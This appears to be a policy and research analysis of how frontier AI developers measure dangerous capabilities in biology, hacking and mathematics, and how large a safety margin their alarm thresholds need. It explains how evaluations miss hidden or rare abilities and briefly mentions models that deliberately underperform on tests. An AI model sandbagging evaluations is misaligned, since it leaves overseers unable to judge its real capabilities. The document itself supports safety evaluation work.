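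OpenAI did not act because of a jump in scores. ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, did about as well as o3 on most biology tests. SecureBio gave it 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, and it failed them too. It did better on ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature, answering four correctly where o3 averaged 1.5. On the protocol-repair test it scored higher than any earlier model but still below the median expert. (OpenAI had once reported 43% for o3 on that test, just above the expert median, and then lowered the figure after further work to exclude contaminated results.)

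OpenAI concedes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that each recent improvement looked minor, but that enough of them together could carry a model over the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent was the first OpenAI product to get the High rating.

### Trials with novices

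Trials with volunteers measure uplift directly. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without it}}$$

The first trials reviewed found almost no uplift. The think tank RAND had 15 teams plan an attack on paper, and the uplift ratio was 0.94, where 1 means no uplift. OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to biological threats, and the ratio was 1.15. Neither result differed significantly from 1. Anthropic later asked people to draft plans for acquiring a weapon and measured ratios of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, but did not publish the number of participants.

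Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran a broader computer-based study, with eight sets of biology tasks and a choice of several leading models. Their headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

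Novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test without models and 27.7% with them, which put them ahead of the experts. The comparison is rough because only ten volunteers took the written tests, and the experts had at most 30 minutes per question while novices had ample time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a physical laboratory, where earlier trials had been small or short. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to models as well as the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The models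 included o3 and Claude Opus 4, with their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial covers roughly the generation for which OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their safeguards.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, readers can conclude very little about small effects. One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have changed the ratio of the two completion rates from 0.79 to 1.23. The researchers calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A fivefold effect would have raised completion to about a third, and they would almost certainly have detected it in a trial of this size.

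Other results were slightly more favourable to the models. When the task was to grow human cells, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21. Counting only complete successes hid this partial progress, as exact-match scoring does in arithmetic.

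Hardly anyone had expected so few people to finish. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% would finish without AI models and 27% with them.

### Why exam scores rose faster than uplift

The way the exams are marked explains part of the rise in scores. Suppose a question has six statements, and a person judges each one independently and gets credit only if all six judgments are right. A score of 5.1% then requires 61% accuracy on each statement, and a score of 27.7% requires 81%. A fivefold rise in the exam score can therefore come from a much smaller rise in accuracy on each statement. The gain is still real, since novices with models also did better when Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers.

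Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the exam questions, using technical language and including the relevant details. A novice at a laboratory bench has to work out what to ask and whether to trust the answer. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models submitted their first materials requests sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often.

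Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many participants got less out of the models than they could have. In the laboratory study, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for advice. In the computer study, models working alone often beat novices using them. But more use would not necessarily have helped, because the heaviest users in the laboratory were no more successful at growing cells.

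Zhang, Knight and colleagues conclude that models are removing the need for expertise, one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons. They want developers either to show that their models do not make dangerous biology much easier or to install much stronger safeguards. Hong and colleagues conclude that exams may overestimate how much models help novices in a laboratory, and that the average benefit was probably modest. But they warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models, tools and users' skills will all improve.

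These conclusions are compatible because one study tested knowledge and the other tested physical work, and making a weapon requires both. The laboratory trial is the better guide to what an average novice could do with the models of mid-2025. It is a weaker guide to what an unusually able or persistent novice could do, and it did not test any model from 2026.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

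In 2025, developers began adding safeguards when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous, rather than waiting for proof that it was. Anthropic requires stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 for the second reason.

If the evidence puts a model's uplift between *l* and *u*, a developer who waits for proof that uplift has reached a threshold *T* acts when *l* ≥ *T*, while one who follows the "cannot rule out" rule acts when *u* ≥ *T*. The pooled laboratory estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. With a threshold of 2, only the second developer would act, because the trial did not prove that models double a novice's chances but could not rule it out either. With a threshold of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest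 effect that should concern safety researchers, neither would act.

The rule matters most once exams saturate. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model cannot help a novice much, provided the evaluators elicited its best performance, but a high score does not prove that it can. When every new model beats the experts, the exams no longer provide reassurance. Human trials take months, and the rule puts safeguards in place in the meantime.

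Some testing has also been too brief to be reassuring. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and argue that limited access can leave dangerous abilities undetected. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised OpenAI's precautionary rating in *Risky Business*. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same precautionary reasoning to Astra's hacking ability.

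The main criticism of the rule is that it doesn't establish when a model crossed the threshold. OpenAI rated o3 below High and ChatGPT agent High, although their scores were mostly similar. OpenAI also treated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as High, and again said it lacked definitive evidence. Nobody can say which of these models first had the ability, or whether any of them did.

That makes OpenAI's early warnings almost impossible to check. Its first warning came five months before its decision, but both were the company's own judgements, so the true lead time could be quite different. The safeguards came late if o3 could already help novices in the way OpenAI feared, and months early if no model could do so until 2026. The laboratory trial favours the second possibility for average novices, but its interval is too wide to be conclusive.

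The rule also makes safeguards hard to remove. Anthropic said it might lift ASL-3 from Claude Opus 4 if further tests put the model below the threshold, and it acknowledges that the protections can block legitimate questions. But saturated exams cannot show that the model is below the threshold.

Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is still rated High for biological capability, more than 13 months after ChatGPT agent received that rating. The cybersecurity rating of OpenAI's models rose from High to Critical in seven months. Biological ability may be growing more slowly, or it may be harder to measure.

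### Estimating uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to predict a new model's uplift from benchmark scores takes the form of a regression, a formula fitted to the results of past trials:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Each *B* is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits the uplift observed so far. Developers would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose estimated uplift exceeds the set limit. The choice of benchmarks would depend on the danger being assessed. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining graduate-level exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions.

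Stronger models helped people more in Anthropic's trials of one virus-related task, where the measured uplift was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the measurements are noisy. When people drafted acquisition plans, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 2.1 in one Anthropic report and 1.5 in another. That gap of 0.6 is almost as large as the 0.65 difference between the weakest and strongest models on the virus task.

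The ratio is also unstable when hardly anyone succeeds without a model. If nobody does, *U* is infinite, which could easily happen by chance. If the true success rate without a model is 1%, a group of 76 people will have no successes almost half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues would still treat an infinite *U* as a sign that the model has made a previously impossible task possible.

A formula fitted to written tasks would mostly predict performance on written tasks, and the laboratory trial suggests that gains on those tasks carry over only partly to physical work. To predict laboratory uplift, researchers would need several more trials on the scale of Hong and colleagues', with newer models. They could learn more from each trial by fitting the formula to the number of steps people complete, since far more people make partial progress than finish.

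## Whether a dangerous threshold can be crossed without a measurable precursor

Evaluators were sometimes late to recognise what models could do in hacking and biology. Perhaps there was no early sign, or there was one that nobody was measuring, and better tests would help only in the second case.

A model could become dangerous without warning in several ways. Someone might discover a method that brings out a skill the model already has. A harmful behaviour might be too rare to show up in tests but almost certain to occur over billions of uses. The model might be unable to complete a long task until it becomes reliable at one last step, or it might have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test.

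### Skills that later methods bring out

A model can pass a safety test and become more dangerous afterwards, with the same weights, because someone finds a better prompt or connects it to a new tool. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how large such gains can be. They measured each one as a compute-equivalent gain:

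$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

*C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Time at fivefold growth a year | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | over 16 months | none |
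| An agent program that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on coding | over 17 months | none |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | over 22 months | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | over 67 on hard mathematics | over 31 months | 10% |

Most of the techniques reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

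Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced the techniques instead of running their own experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers had an incentive to choose tests on which their techniques did well. A large estimate can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high, because it comes from a model with too little training for its size, and data from other models gave much lower values. Davidson and colleagues are more confident in the overall picture than in any single estimate.

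Evaluators can apply existing techniques before release and measure the gains, but a technique invented later may bring out a skill the model already had. At best, evaluators can treat the measured score as a lower bound and assume that future gains will resemble past ones.

Newer models may also find better ways to use older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds, which are programs that organise another model's work, for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 71.1% on the tests with scaffolds that Opus wrote at low reasoning effort, and 85.6% with those it wrote at its highest setting. It made half as many errors without being retrained.

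A model sometimes scores low only because the test stopped too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 points on average. Scores rose by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam but hardly changed on a software test and a medical one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at lower token limits, while newer ones generally continued to improve. A fixed limit can therefore hide more of a newer model's ability than an older one's.

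A simple precursor of this kind of hidden ability is a score that is still rising when the token budget runs out. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. Feedback can matter as much as the token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9 points without feedback and 25 when models learned whether each answer was right. An attacker trying to break into a server can usually tell whether each attempt worked.

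More generally, a model that deliberately underperforms can make any test score misleading.

### Behaviour too rare for a test

Suppose a model gives usable instructions for making a poison once in 100 million uses. A test of 10,000 uses would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching this, but a billion uses would produce about ten cases.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. For each query, the method estimates an elicitation probability, the chance that a single response will show the harmful behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every response in the test looked safe. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high the highest probabilities will be in a larger set of queries.

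The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. That gives

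$$-\ln Q(n) = k\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where *k* and γ are positive constants. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The formula has the same shape as the direct one for forecasting benchmark scores, with queries in place of compute.

In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query |
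|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong. With a billion queries, however, an attacker could expect to find one that works almost half the time. (Measuring the tiny values does not take millions of attempts, because the developer can read off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text.)

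Jones and colleagues tested the method with up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would fall within it if the true value were 9%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

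A smaller test, closer to real misuse, sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

These results show that rare behaviour can have a measurable precursor, but they cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion uses would be a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and a new style of attack could succeed far more often than the formula predicts.

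### When the last step becomes reliable

An ability can also improve smoothly and still have abrupt consequences. If a model can reliably do 31 of an attack's 32 steps, its chance of completing the attack equals its chance of doing the remaining step. If that chance rises steadily from 1% to 90% over several models, so does the chance of a complete attack.

Partial credit can misrepresent how close a model is to completing a 32-step attack. If the model lacks only the skill for the last step, it scores 31 points, or 97%, and gaining that skill raises its score only to 100%. If it lacks only the skill for the tenth step, it never reaches the later ones and scores 9 points, or 28%, so it seems far from success. Average pretraining loss would not reveal the gap either if the missing skill is rare.

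An evaluator could find the gap by replaying part of a successful attack, as van Adrichem and colleagues suggest, and letting the model continue from different points. If the model completes everything from step 11 onwards, only step 10 is preventing it from finishing the attack, and repeated attempts at that step would show how fast its success rate is rising. This method is harder to use when each step depends on choices the model made earlier.

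McFadyen and colleagues distinguish between the tasks within a model's reach, which it solves in at least two of five attempts, and its reliability, which is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks. Newer models improved on both measures in capture-the-flag challenges, especially harder ones. If a model solves a task only occasionally, the next generation may therefore well solve it reliably. But two successes in five attempts may already be enough for a determined attacker.

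Cost can create a threshold too. Suppose one attempt at an attack costs $4,000 and a success brings in $200,000. The attack becomes profitable once its success rate passes 2%. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts could easily miss a rise from 1% to 3%, yet that rise would make the attack profitable. An evaluator who has studied the attacker's costs as well as the model could calculate the 2% in advance and foresee the danger.

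### Abilities that nobody thought to test

General measures are of limited help with an ability that has no test. An evaluator in 2026, for instance, could have inferred from OpenAI's loss figures that something unusual was happening, but not which skill to expect.

Outsiders often find new uses before developers do. Davidson and colleagues cite researchers who connected a language model to laboratory robots that synthesise chemicals, and an agent that looked someone up online and drafted a personalised phishing email. They suggest that developers monitor how people use their models and restrict risky additions. Monitoring can reveal an ability early in its spread, but only after somebody has found it, and it doesn't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

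Developers who keep their old models can run a new test on all of them to see whether performance had been rising. The result comes too late to warn anyone about the first capable model, but it shows whether earlier testing would have given a warning, and forecasters can extrapolate from the curve.

### The open mathematical problems solved in 2026

A test of this kind would be especially useful for mathematics, where AI progress surprised many experts in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

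Scores on mathematics tests had been rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems, school mathematics was still a challenge for models in mid-2024. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the end of that year, models were solving extremely hard problems designed for top experts. McFadyen and colleagues also found that, from May 2025 to March 2026, models gained more reach on FrontierMath than on any of the other five tests they compared, though the comparison used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

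All those problems had known answers, and the early evidence on unsolved ones was harder to interpret. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025 on a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of them had been solved years earlier, and the total counts solutions by people and AI together. AI had solved several Erdős problems by early 2026, but Epoch AI noted that nobody knew how hard people had tried to solve them.

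Epoch AI nevertheless thought it likely that AI would "soon" solve problems that no human had solved. Other expectations were more cautious. In an interview before the wave, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed whether AI could ever solve the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Epoch AI titled the interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, where "jagged" means strong on some problems and weak on others.

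In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). Epoch AI regards that result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). In August, OpenAI's Astra solved several more problems that had been open for at least ten years and improved a 1978 limit on how densely spheres can be packed (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*).

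On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and fully solved 63% of the 372. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. Almost all came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

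One of the October results was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the hypothesis itself.

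The kind of wave that came was foreseeable, because scores were climbing steeply and Epoch AI had publicly said what was likely to come next. The timing was hard to predict. "Soon" could have meant three months or three years, and the reactions suggest that few mathematicians expected so much within 2026. However, mathematicians who send in their reactions two days after such news may be more surprised than most, and some may not have followed AI test scores. The size of the wave was even harder to foresee, since the step from a few Erdős problems to a third of the most-discussed problems in mathematics was far larger than earlier scores implied.

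Forecasters had much better evidence after May. Anyone who treated the first major disproof as a warning had about five months before the October release. But OpenAI chose when to publish, so the actual gap between the models may have been different.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the October mathematics results, though he expected some to follow if people came to understand the new ideas. An equally abrupt gain in hacking ability might leave defenders much less time to respond, because a working attack is useful immediately.

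Small tests could easily have missed early signs of this ability. The October model fully solved about 234 of 4,000 problems, or 6%. If OpenAI had tested it on only ten of them, it would have had a 55% chance of solving none. An earlier model with a tenth of that success rate would probably have scored zero on a test of 100 problems, but would have solved about 23 of all 4,000.

Running older models on the same 4,000 problems would show whether their success rate had been rising. The experiment is still possible if the models work offline, because those that finished training before the proofs came out cannot have memorised them. A steady rise would mean the wave had a precursor that more testing could have found. If the older models solved nothing, a sudden change would become more plausible.

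### No precursor, or none that anyone looked for

One argument that a precursor always exists is that training changes a model's parameters in many small updates, so an ability has to develop from something earlier. Studies of small networks, repeated sampling, hints and fine-tuning have all revealed early signs of abilities that ordinary tests missed. Supporters of this view can therefore attribute every surprise so far to poor measurement.

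The best reply is that a precursor is easy to find after the ability has appeared. Thousands of quantities change as a model trains, and some of them will have risen before any ability appeared. To anticipate a new danger, evaluators would have to pick the right quantity beforehand, without any models that already have the dangerous ability to learn from. Part of the cause may also lie outside the model, such as a new prompting method. Chance matters too, because two small networks with the same design and training data can end up with different skills.

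Both arguments hold, because one is about whether something changes and the other is about whether anyone could recognise the change in time. Safety depends on recognition, because even if some sign always exists, it is little help to a developer who has no way to identify it.

Showing that no precursor existed would take a thorough search. Evaluators would have to choose several plausible measures in advance, make enough attempts to detect tiny success rates, and test closely spaced models with hints and fine-tuning. If every measure stayed flat until the ability appeared, that would be strong evidence of a crossing without a precursor. The cyber, biological and mathematical records contain no such search, so the surprises in them cannot settle the question.

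The closest work to such a search is Hu and colleagues' PassUntil study, in which some small models failed every attempt at a task. But zero successes in 100,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. Hu and colleagues also did not give the models parts of the solution, which might have shown that some were closer to success than others.

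## How often to test and how large a safety margin to keep

Developers have to set alarm levels without knowing whether the next dangerous ability will have a precursor they can measure. They can still work out how large a safety margin an alarm needs, because that depends mainly on how fast ability grows, how often they test and how long safeguards take to build.

### The margin formula

Suppose that ability doubles every *D* months, the developer tests every *T* months, and safeguards take *S* months to put in place. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level. Nobody reacts until the next test, *T* months later, and the safeguards are ready *S* months after that. In the meantime, ability grows by a factor of

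$$2^{(T+S)/D}$$

so the alarm has to sit at least that far below the danger level. These are some values:

| Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Margin if ability doubles every 7 months | Margin if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (continuous testing) | 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.3 | 10.8 |

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months, and some of its later estimates are below three and a half months. Since only the sum of *T* and *S* matters, preparing safeguards a month faster helps a developer as much as testing a month sooner. Testing alone can't remove the part of the margin that comes from *S*.

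Overestimating *D* can leave no time to prepare. Suppose a developer assumes that ability doubles every seven months and sets the alarm a factor of 1.8 below the danger level. If ability actually doubles every three and a half months, it grows 1.8-fold in three months, and a model family that was just under the alarm at one test will have reached the danger level by the next.

The formula also assumes smooth growth and accurate tests. A fuller version multiplies the margin by *J*, an allowance for a one-off jump, and *E*, an allowance for forecast error and weak elicitation:

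$$M = 2^{(T+S)/D} \times J \times E$$

With three-month intervals and the faster doubling time, a jump of 2 raises the margin from 3.3 to 6.6. If *E* is also 1.5, the margin becomes 9.8. A jump of 2 is not extreme, since Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. That lead is a factor of 2 for an ability that doubles every seven months and a factor of 4 for one that doubles every three and a half months. An *E* of 1.5 may be too low for a model that outsiders can modify, because most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

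Multiplying two worst cases may be too cautious if they have unrelated causes. A statistician would instead add the squares of their logarithms, take the square root and convert back, which reduces the combined allowance from 3 to 2.2 and the total margin to 7.3. But a new training method can both cause a jump and leave evaluators with little practice at eliciting the new models' best performance, and in that case the full product is safer.

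A round of tests can also miss a model that has passed the alarm level. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting such a model, the developer has a one in five chance of having to wait for a second round. In that case, the delay grows from six months to nine, and the margin needed at the faster rate rises from 3.3 to 5.9.

A developer who stops training as soon as the alarm sounds needs a smaller margin, because ability no longer grows while staff build the safeguards. Only *T* remains in the exponent, and the margin at the faster rate drops from 3.3 to 1.8. The smaller margin is enough only if the developer actually stops, and stopping does not prevent competitors from continuing to train.

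### Margins in compute, index points and test scores

Developers have often stated margins in compute. If compute grows *g*-fold a year, a margin of *M* lasts

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}$$

If compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold margin lasts about ten months. Most policies that use such figures refer to effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and efficiency each rise threefold in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year.

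| Margin | At 5× a year | At 9× a year | At 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4× | 10 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6× | 13 months | 10 months | 5 months |

For six months of protection, a developer needs a margin equal to the square root of *g*, which is 2.2, 3 or 9 at these three rates. A fixed multiple of compute therefore gives much less time when training methods improve quickly.

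On an index like the ECI, a six-month margin at Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year is 7 points. Allowing for another jump like the one in 2024 raises the margin to nearly 12 points.

Percentages on a test are harder to convert. Suppose a ten-step task becomes dangerous when a model averages half an error per attempt, which corresponds to a 60% completion rate. If errors halve every three and a half months, a margin of 3.3 puts the alarm at 1.6 errors, or a completion rate of 17%. A margin of 6.6 puts it at 3.3 errors, or 1.9%. A model at that level has about a 15% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. An adequate margin can therefore put the alarm where an all-or-nothing score is close to zero, so the developer has to set it on a graded score instead.

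### What policies and laws require

None of the main rules in force in December 2026 appears to set a numerical margin, although one earlier policy did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It operates alongside the Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds. Some older versions are included here for comparison:

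| Rule | What prompts tests or reports | Margin | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months of post-training gains | Sixfold in effective compute | Needed to establish the margin |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold rise, or six months of post-training gains | No number | Informal estimates of how scaling will change results |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable models | No number | Plans for monitoring, but no dated forecast |
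| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | A buffer of unstated size | Implied by the alert thresholds |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Before a model moves from research to staff use, and from there to release | "Appropriate", no number | Foreseeable conditions that would overturn a decision to accept the risk |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Trigger points that the developer sets, and reports at least every six months | "Appropriate", no number | Estimated time until a model passes the next risk tier |
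| California's SB 53, 2025 | Each new frontier model, and internal-use summaries, normally every three months | None | None |

Anthropic's first policy came closest to the formula. It set a sixfold buffer and a fourfold gap between tests, so a model that used the whole gap would have a factor of 1.5 left. That would leave three months to build safeguards at fivefold annual growth, or just over two months at ninefold.

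When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, although reasoning models had arrived a month before it published the review. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

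The 2024 version replaced the number with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic has continued in that direction and now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with evidence that can be up to 30 days old at publication. Just before the next report is due, the latest one may therefore describe models as they were seven months earlier. At the faster doubling time, ability could grow fourfold in that period. To limit this gap, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

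Anthropic's commitment to pause also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to stop development and deployment if it could not put safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has made its firmest commitments to delay depend on what competitors do, because it thinks pausing alone could let the least careful companies set the pace. A company that may keep training after an alarm needs a margin that covers *S* as well as *T*.

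Google DeepMind's alert thresholds closely follow the formula's logic. In the 2025 version of its framework, an alert means that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Each threshold therefore requires a forecast, but outsiders can't check the margin without knowing the assumed growth rate.

OpenAI's 2023 draft of the Preparedness Framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a tighter trigger than either rival's. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage of its life. The article describes *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's statement of 18 November.

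OpenAI uses two rules instead of a numerical margin. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability, and it treats a threshold as crossed if it can't rule that out, as it did for biology in 2025. These rules allow for uncertainty about the model just tested, but growth in ability before the next test needs a separate margin. OpenAI went slightly further in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). The first model it treated as High in that category came out eight weeks later.

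The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the clearest duty to forecast. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and justify that estimate. They may give a range of dates or probabilities. Regulators could compare these estimates with what happens and learn which developers' forecasts are reliable. The Code is less specific about testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

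SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and assessment methods, but lets them choose both. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to McCandlish, most Claude models of 2026 fell below that, so a threshold in raw compute can miss the models it was meant to cover. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal framework, does not depend on compute thresholds.

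### What early alarms cost

With a wide margin, most alarms come long before the danger. Suppose a developer sets a 6.6-fold margin to allow for fast growth and a jump, but ability doubles only every seven months and no jump occurs. Models pass the alarm level 19 months before they become dangerous. If tests are three months apart and safeguards take three months to build, the safeguards are ready 13 to 16 months early. During that time the developer pays for monitoring, and its filters block some legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers.

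Early safeguards that cost *C* and would prevent a harm *H* are worthwhile once the chance that they are needed exceeds *C*/*H*. OpenAI counts more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident as severe. To prevent $1 billion of damage, ignoring any deaths, a hypothetical $20 million of precautions would be justified if the chance of needing them exceeded 2%. The break-even chance would be far lower for a possible pandemic, so a developer should accept many more false alarms about biology than about ordinary fraud.

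Anthropic avoided one false alarm by changing its rules. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and operate on its own. A year later, the company decided that this level did not justify those safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation.

Other developers could use checkpoints in the same way, taking more disruptive steps as the evidence gets stronger. At a margin of 6.6, for example, a developer might only test more often and design safeguards. At 3.3 it would build them, and at 1.8 it would stop training until they were ready. An early false alarm would then take up a few weeks of evaluators' time. But a jump could carry a model past several of these levels at once, so developers would have to start the design work early enough to shorten *S* when that happens.

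### Testing time

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin but can make each test worse. Anthropic finished its last evaluations under its first policy three days after the three-month deadline because staff wanted to improve elicitation. Even then, some of the evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. The company concluded that the schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and doubled the interval.

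Under the formula, if safeguards take three months, testing every six months instead of every three raises the required margin by a factor of 1.35 when ability doubles every seven months, and by 1.8 when it doubles every three and a half. The longer interval is worthwhile only if better testing reduces *E* by a larger factor. Reducing *E* from 2 to 1.5, a factor of 1.33, would almost justify the change at the slower pace but fall well short at the faster one.

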